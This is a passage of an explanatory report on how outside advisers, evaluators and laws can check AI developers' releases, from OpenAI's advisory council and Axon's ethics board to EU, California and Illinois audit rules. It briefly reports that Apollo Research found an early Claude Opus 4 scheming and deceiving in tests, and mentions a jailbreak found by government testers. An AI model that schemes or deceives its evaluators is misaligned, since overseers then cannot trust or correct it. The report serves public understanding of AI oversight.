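OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

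The concern about minors was well founded. At times, OpenAI's system for estimating age reportedly mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate around 12 million of them could have passed as adults.

In March OpenAI indefinitely postponed ChatGPT's adult-content feature. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would first carry out long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

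OpenAI therefore did roughly what the council wanted, but it is hard to tell how much the council contributed to the decision. The launch had already slipped from December before the January meeting. Engineers were struggling to produce explicit text without also producing illegal scenarios. Some employees doubted that the feature served the company's mission, and some investors saw little profit in it compared with the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) attributes the decision to employees' and investors' concerns and does not mention the council.

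The council's unanimous vote was not enough to make OpenAI stop in January, but it may still have mattered indirectly, for example by strengthening the case of employees who already had doubts. A right to a written answer would have helped, because OpenAI would have had to explain then how it planned to keep out the minors its age check failed to catch.

### Three earlier advisory bodies

On March 26, 2019, Google announced a standing council of eight outside advisers on ethical questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met, so it never gave Google any advice.

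Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour. Axon agreed not to sell it. This is one of the clearest cases of outside advice about bias keeping a product off the market, though Axon gave up only a possible future product.

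The board had less success in 2022, when it voted eight to four against a small trial of Taser-carrying drones for police. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. The public dispute stopped the company, at least for a time, after the vote had failed to. Resigning in protest can be powerful, but advisers who resign can't comment on the company's later products.

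In 2016 DeepMind Health, which developed an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with kidney injuries, appointed a panel of independent reviewers. The reviewers could commission their own investigations and published annual reports, which gave them more freedom than most AI evaluators have now. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would join Google, and that a panel designed for a British organisation was unlikely to suit a global one. The panel ended, though its reports remained public. The company could abolish the panel because no law or contract protected it.

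### When an outside warning preceded a change

Developers have often changed safeguards after outsiders broke them. Anthropic, for example, restructured its filters because government testers had found a jailbreak. It is much rarer for an outside group to tell a developer not to release a model at all.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, either publicly or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in the tests. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May. It said that staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, that the cause was the model's excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions, and that further training had largely fixed the problem.

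Anthropic rightly did not release the version that Apollo Research had warned about. It is less clear that the warning was the reason, because Anthropic's staff had also noticed the problem and would probably have kept training the model anyway. Anthropic also judged for itself that the problem was largely fixed. Still, it deserves credit for publishing a recommendation it could easily have withheld.

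Across these cases, developers acted most readily on advice that let them keep the product, such as advice to improve a filter or do another round of training. OpenAI and Axon initially resisted advice to abandon products they had already decided to build, and gave way only when employees, investors or the public objected as well. These are only a handful of cases, chosen partly because somebody wrote about them, but the pattern is plausible because developers lose much less by repairing a product than by giving it up.

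### What developers promise

Some developers have made written promises about when they would hold back a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of 12 companies for managing catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

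The policies are weakest in the parts that would determine how a company responds to an outside warning. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. If an evaluator reported that a model was dangerous, neither the evaluator nor the public could tell from the policy what the company had to do next.

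Low scores are partly expected in a young industry. The study also graded documents rather than behaviour, so a company might score well for a detailed policy that it ignores, or badly for a vague one even though it is cautious in practice. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the companies could promise much more without inventing anything.

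Some companies also weakened their policies over time without a clear justification, and several measure their risks relative to competitors' models. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs and still keep their promises.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most direct requirement. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that the code exempts models comparable to one already shown to be safe, and developers that cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Because there are few qualified evaluators, a developer that gave them a week's notice might find them all busy, and whether it was exempt would depend on what counts as a reasonable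 effort.

Before release, signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report that includes the results of outside evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The evaluators cannot stop the release. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the Act's rules on these models would become enforceable in August 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones. The Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it if it refuses.

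California instead requires disclosure. Under its law SB 53, enacted in September 2025, large developers must publish a safety policy that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. These duties cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they would not apply to a very capable model trained with less.

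An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement would not have taken effect until 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, but legislators removed it before the bill passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without such checks the state might enforce the law only in egregious cases. The developers' vague policies make enforcement even harder, because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own policy, and a policy that only promises to "consider" something is hard to break.

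Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The auditors will examine whether a developer followed the law and its own safety policy, and the developer must publish a summary. The audits will start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and are not tied to the launch of each model.

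In 2026, California's governor signed one bill to develop standards for assessing AI systems and another to register auditors, CIO Dive reported. The standards bill prepares for compulsory audits but lets companies decide whether to seek an assessment.

At the federal level, companies have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord, which they signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The companies will have to choose their auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

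Congress is considering stronger measures. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares Trahan's later revision of the bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

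| Rule or proposal | Status | Role for outsiders | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Independent evaluation, with two exemptions | None for evaluators; the Commission can act under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Law | Developer discloses how far it used them | None |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Law, with audits from 2028 | Annual audit | None for auditors |
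| White House Accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent audits, in the bill as introduced | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government evaluation | Government approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could block a dangerous model |

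### Should anyone outside be able to stop a release?

The main argument for making expert feedback binding is that a developer otherwise has to judge warnings that could cost it money to act on. Competition makes this harder, since a company that delays a release alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. A rule that applies to every company removes much of that disadvantage.

Some developers now accept the argument. In 2024 Anthropic expected the law to require third-party testing eventually, but thought it was not yet clear what kind would work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced models to airplanes and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes both statements.

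An obvious objection is that review would delay releases. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement for government assessment only works if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. That could be hard with a model like GPT-4o, which had five major updates in its first year. OpenAI expected the faulty update to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance. A regulator would have missed that update if it reviewed only new models, but it would need a very large staff to review every update.

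The science of evaluating AI systems is also unsettled. California business groups, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, argued in a letter about an earlier audit bill that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no comprehensive standards. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but evaluators have struggled to get clear results from recent models.

A veto based on unreliable tests can block more acceptable models than dangerous ones. If 5 of 100 new models were too dangerous to release, and a test caught four of them but also failed 10% of the acceptable ones, the regulator would block about 14 models, roughly ten of them acceptable. That might be justified if it prevented four catastrophes, but not if it only stopped four models from flattering their users. A power to delay would do less harm, since developers of acceptable models would lose only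 a few weeks while their models were retested.

The third objection is capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Developers that choose and pay their own auditors may prefer lenient ones. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that sponsored California's standards bill, argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could reward accuracy if auditors were penalized for their mistakes, but otherwise it could reward leniency. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. But government testers face political pressure, and the power to block products gives companies and politicians more reason to try to influence whoever holds it.

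These objections are strongest against a general veto. They have little force against requiring developers to answer serious findings in writing, which delays nothing and does not depend on the outsider being right. A power to delay release briefly would suit cases like GPT-5.5, where a tester had found a serious fault and only needed a working version to check the repair. A veto is easiest to justify for catastrophic risks, where a single mistake could kill many people and others would suffer most of the harm.

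Bias would still fall outside most of these powers. Amodei's proposal covers hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers worse. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, through causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A model that gives slightly worse advice to millions of people because of their ethnicity would not qualify.

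A California bill on AI in healthcare would require developers to make reasonable efforts to identify systems with biased effects. An earlier version would also have required them to submit those systems to independent auditors, but that requirement was gone by July 2026.
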